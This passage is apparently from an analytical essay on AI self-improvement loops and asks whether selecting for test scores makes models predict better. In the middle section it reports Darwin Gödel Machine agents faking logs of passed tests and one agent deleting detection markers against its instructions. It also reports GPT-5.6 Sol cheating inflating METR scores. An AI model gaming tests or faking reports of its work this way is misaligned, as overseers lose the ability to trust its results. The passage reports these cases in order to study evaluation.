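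*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) trains the agent for this purpose. The agent receives the current program and a log of recent experiments, then proposes an edit. The result determines its reward, which is used to update its weights. This training rewards the agent for learning which edits lower the log loss. But the test scores the small model's forecasts of text, not the agent's forecasts of its experiments, and the agent might do well just by learning a few kinds of edit that usually work.

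### Selecting for cheaper computation

Developers can also fix the level of accuracy and select for speed. The company Prime Intellect had coding agents reduce the number of training steps that a small model needs to reach a set log loss. The agents could change the optimizer, its schedule and some other settings. They carried out about 10,000 runs, and the best reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. The finished model predicts no better, because the target loss stays the same.

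AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can improve almost any program a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, and the evaluator scores and ranks the results. The best correct programs go into a database that the language models draw on in the next round. The ranking can also favor variety, for example in program length, so AlphaEvolve may keep several different designs.

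*Agentic System for Harder Problems* reports that Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so they were helping to build their successors. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, the system made an important kernel (a small program for a basic operation, here matrix multiplication) 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The evaluator measured the kernel's speed, and the kernel still had to multiply correctly, so a Gemini model trained for the same number of steps would make essentially the same predictions with either version.

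*Dream-RSI* (2026) describes a newer system that also searches for faster kernels without changing what they compute. One of its kernels combines several operations and leaves simple steps, such as scaling and averaging, until the end. This reduces computation but gives a neural network no new information about the world.

Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups on a narrower task. It gives its Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

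These figures measure Claude's skill at improving one piece of code, not how much faster Anthropic develops its models. Engineers have already optimized the code that companies use for their largest models, so it has less room for improvement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at only about twice its earlier rate, even on well-specified tasks.

If developers use such savings for more training, prediction improves by much less than the speed-up. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and co-authors found that the log loss of language models falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing used in training. By this rule, the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved would lower Gemini's log loss by about 0.05% if Google used it all for further training. Three times as much computing would lower the log loss by about 5%, and 52 times as much by about 18%. The rule can't hold forever,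 because log loss can't fall below the entropy of the text.

Developers might instead use the savings to run more experiments, lower their prices or train a smaller model for longer, so whether prediction improves depends on what they want.

AlphaEvolve's other uses show that what it improves depends on what the evaluator measures. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequences, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also reduced unnecessary writing to storage in a Google database by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. AlphaEvolve can produce better predictors, but it has no general tendency to do so when the evaluator measures something else.

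### Selecting for solved tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and co-authors published in 2025, comes closer to a system that rewrites itself. It replaces the proofs of the original Gödel machine with scores on programming tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly picks one, favoring those with high scores or few descendants. The chosen agent examines records of its failures and rewrites its own program. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, so a version with a lower score can later become the ancestor of a better one.

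The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Ren and colleagues distinguish between changes to a model's weights and changes to its scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it). The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the scaffold, so its language model's log loss on any given text couldn't change. Its agents improved by acquiring better tools for viewing and editing files, and by making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. This is good evidence that a system can solve many more tasks even if its neural network predicts no better.

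The result is less clear for the agent as a whole. Under the broad definition, a world model can include information from anywhere in a system. An agent that can find and read exactly the lines of code it needs may have better information about the program it is repairing, even if its language model hasn't changed.

Some of the agents also faked logs of passing tests that they had never run, and later relied on those logs as if they were real. The logs left the agents with false information about their own work, but didn't directly raise their scores, because SWE-bench runs its own tests.

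The researchers then tried to solve this problem with self-improvement. They scored agents on how well they avoided making up tool results, which they detected using markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to. This change passed the acceptance test without making the agent more honest, much as Ring and Orseau's agents increase their reward by altering what they observe.

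METR's June 2026 tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can affect a task score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, but over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the higher figure is weak evidence of the model's ability. A self-improvement process that couldn't detect cheating might still count such a rise as progress.

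A model needs some knowledge of how a test works to cheat on it. If cheating can raise the score, selecting for that score might therefore improve the model's forecasts, but mainly its forecasts of how the grader will respond. This would be a narrow form of value equivalence, in which the system models whatever determines its score and can neglect the problems the score was meant to represent.

Developers of loops like autoresearch often rely on instructions to prevent this. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes instructions not to modify the time limit, the data or the scoring function. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions in such a loop with nobody watching. It compares Claude Code and Codex on a program that detects verses in transcripts of Quran recitation, to test whether they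 pursue the intended goal or just the literal score.

A score can also mislead when nobody cheats. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that read a language model's internal activity. The process routinely included working out why results on separate data were worse than the scores AlphaEvolve was optimizing.

### How the tests compare

The table lists the main cases. Anthropic's task differs from the others because Anthropic uses it to measure Claude, not to decide which version of Claude to keep.

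| System | What changes | What the test measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | Training code of a small language model | Log loss after five minutes of training | 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte in one night |
| Parameter Golf | A small language model and its code | Log loss, with a limit on size | Baseline of 1.22 bits per byte; 1.12 for the top entry outside the record track |
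| Prime Intellect's agents | Optimizer and training settings | Steps needed to reach a fixed log loss | 2,930 steps, against a human 2,990 |
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini | Code for multiplying matrices | Running time, with correct results | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time |
| Anthropic's task | Training code of a small AI model | Running time | About 3 times faster in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 |
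| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program, but not its language model | Programming tasks solved | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |

Forecasts improved most directly in systems that were scored on them, such as autoresearch, so those cases provide little evidence about the weak convergence claim. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine could be used to test that claim, but their developers didn't report whether forecasts improved along with task scores.

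The *nanochat* leaderboard ranks entries by the time they take to reach a task score, so a change can improve an entry's rank even if it makes prediction worse. In a small example from February 2026, Karpathy increased the amount of text that the model processes in each training step. Compared with the previous entry, training time fell from 2.91 hours to 2.76 and the CORE score rose from 0.2578 to 0.2602, but the log loss got slightly worse, rising from 0.74504 to 0.74645 bits per byte. Differences this small could be due to chance, and a person made this change rather than an agent.

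Researchers could test the weak claim by measuring the accuracy of forecasts that a self-improvement process doesn't select for. For example, they could ask each version of the Darwin Gödel Machine how likely its latest repair is to pass a hidden set of tests, and calculate the log loss of its answers. If this loss fell over many generations on the same problems, while selection depended only on solved tasks, that would directly support the weak claim. They would also need to check that the agents hadn't just become so likely to succeed that their results were easier to predict.

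### Similar answers and different designs

The strong claim requires the systems to become more alike, not just more capable. On one mathematical problem, *Dream-RSI* lists four systems with the same score, 2.635983, although they use three different sets of language models. Different systems may well find the same answer if a problem has a single best one. On another problem, two systems that both used Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with different scores, 1.144047 and 1.145427. Neither result shows that the systems were becoming more similar.

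*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* provides a closer example because it compares designs. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 probes, and the researchers selected one from early in the run and one from the end. The paper reports that both resembled MultiMax, a design the researchers also studied. The similarity suggests that MultiMax suits the task. But both probes came from the same run, so the later one may have inherited the idea from a shared ancestor. Similar designs from separate runs with different language models would be stronger evidence.

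Parameter Golf gives some evidence against a single best design. Most language models use the transformer architecture, but OpenAI found that alternatives were sometimes competitive on the track for entries that weren't trying to set a record. Half of the ranked entries on that track beat the baseline. The contest was short and its models were tiny, so one design might still prove best with much more computing.

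Agents can also narrow their search for reasons unrelated to which design is best. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes "algorithmic mode collapse" in loops like autoresearch. In roughly the first 60 rounds, an agent tried many kinds of change, such as adjusting the optimizer, replacing part of the architecture and training on longer passages, but its edits later became less varied. This could look like convergence, but the agent may simply keep proposing the kinds of edit it knows best.

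Shared sources can also make designs similar. In a later round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public project on training small models. The agent tried several architectural changes, some of which helped, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Other agents that searched the same project might adopt the same changes, and their models would then be similar even if other designs would have worked equally well.

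### Who chooses the test

People chose the acceptance test for every system in the table. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on outside benchmarks and criteria that people designed. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier example, EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules for solving problems. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

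These systems therefore show what developers select for, not what a system would choose for itself. Log loss is a practical choice because developers can use it to detect small differences between versions of a language model after five minutes of training, when the model can do hardly any useful work. According to Kahn, Karpathy says that agents could optimize any measure that takes reasonably little compute to calculate. If developers switched to a different measure, the same agents would select for that instead.

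Some methods let an AI system help judge its own progress. Weston and Foerster list methods in which a model generates its own feedback or rewards, and say researchers still need to establish how reliable those judgments are. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators change along with its agents. They also report that most autonomous loops soon stop improving, and that language models often get worse when they revise their own reasoning without outside feedback.

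Prediction can get worse in such a loop. When each generation of models trains on text that earlier generations wrote, the text becomes less varied and the models lose information about the original data, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose that 1% of real sentences use a rare construction, but only 0.1% of the sentences a model writes do. A successor that learned this lower rate would need about 3.3 more bits to encode each real instance. It could predict its predecessor's writing very well but human writing less well.

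These failures don't show that a more capable system would neglect prediction if it could choose its own test. Present systems may be bad at evaluating their own changes, and a system that could recognize the damage might look for new data. Model collapse does show that lower log loss on a system's own output is poor evidence of a better world model.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an informal experiment that left the AI more freedom. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, without telling it how. When he then asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated various changes, with some success. The new model was far less capable than the system that built it. The system chose which changes to try, but it was still carrying out Conitzer's request. To learn what a system would select for on its own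 behalf, researchers would need one that has its own stable goals and controls which changes to itself it keeps.
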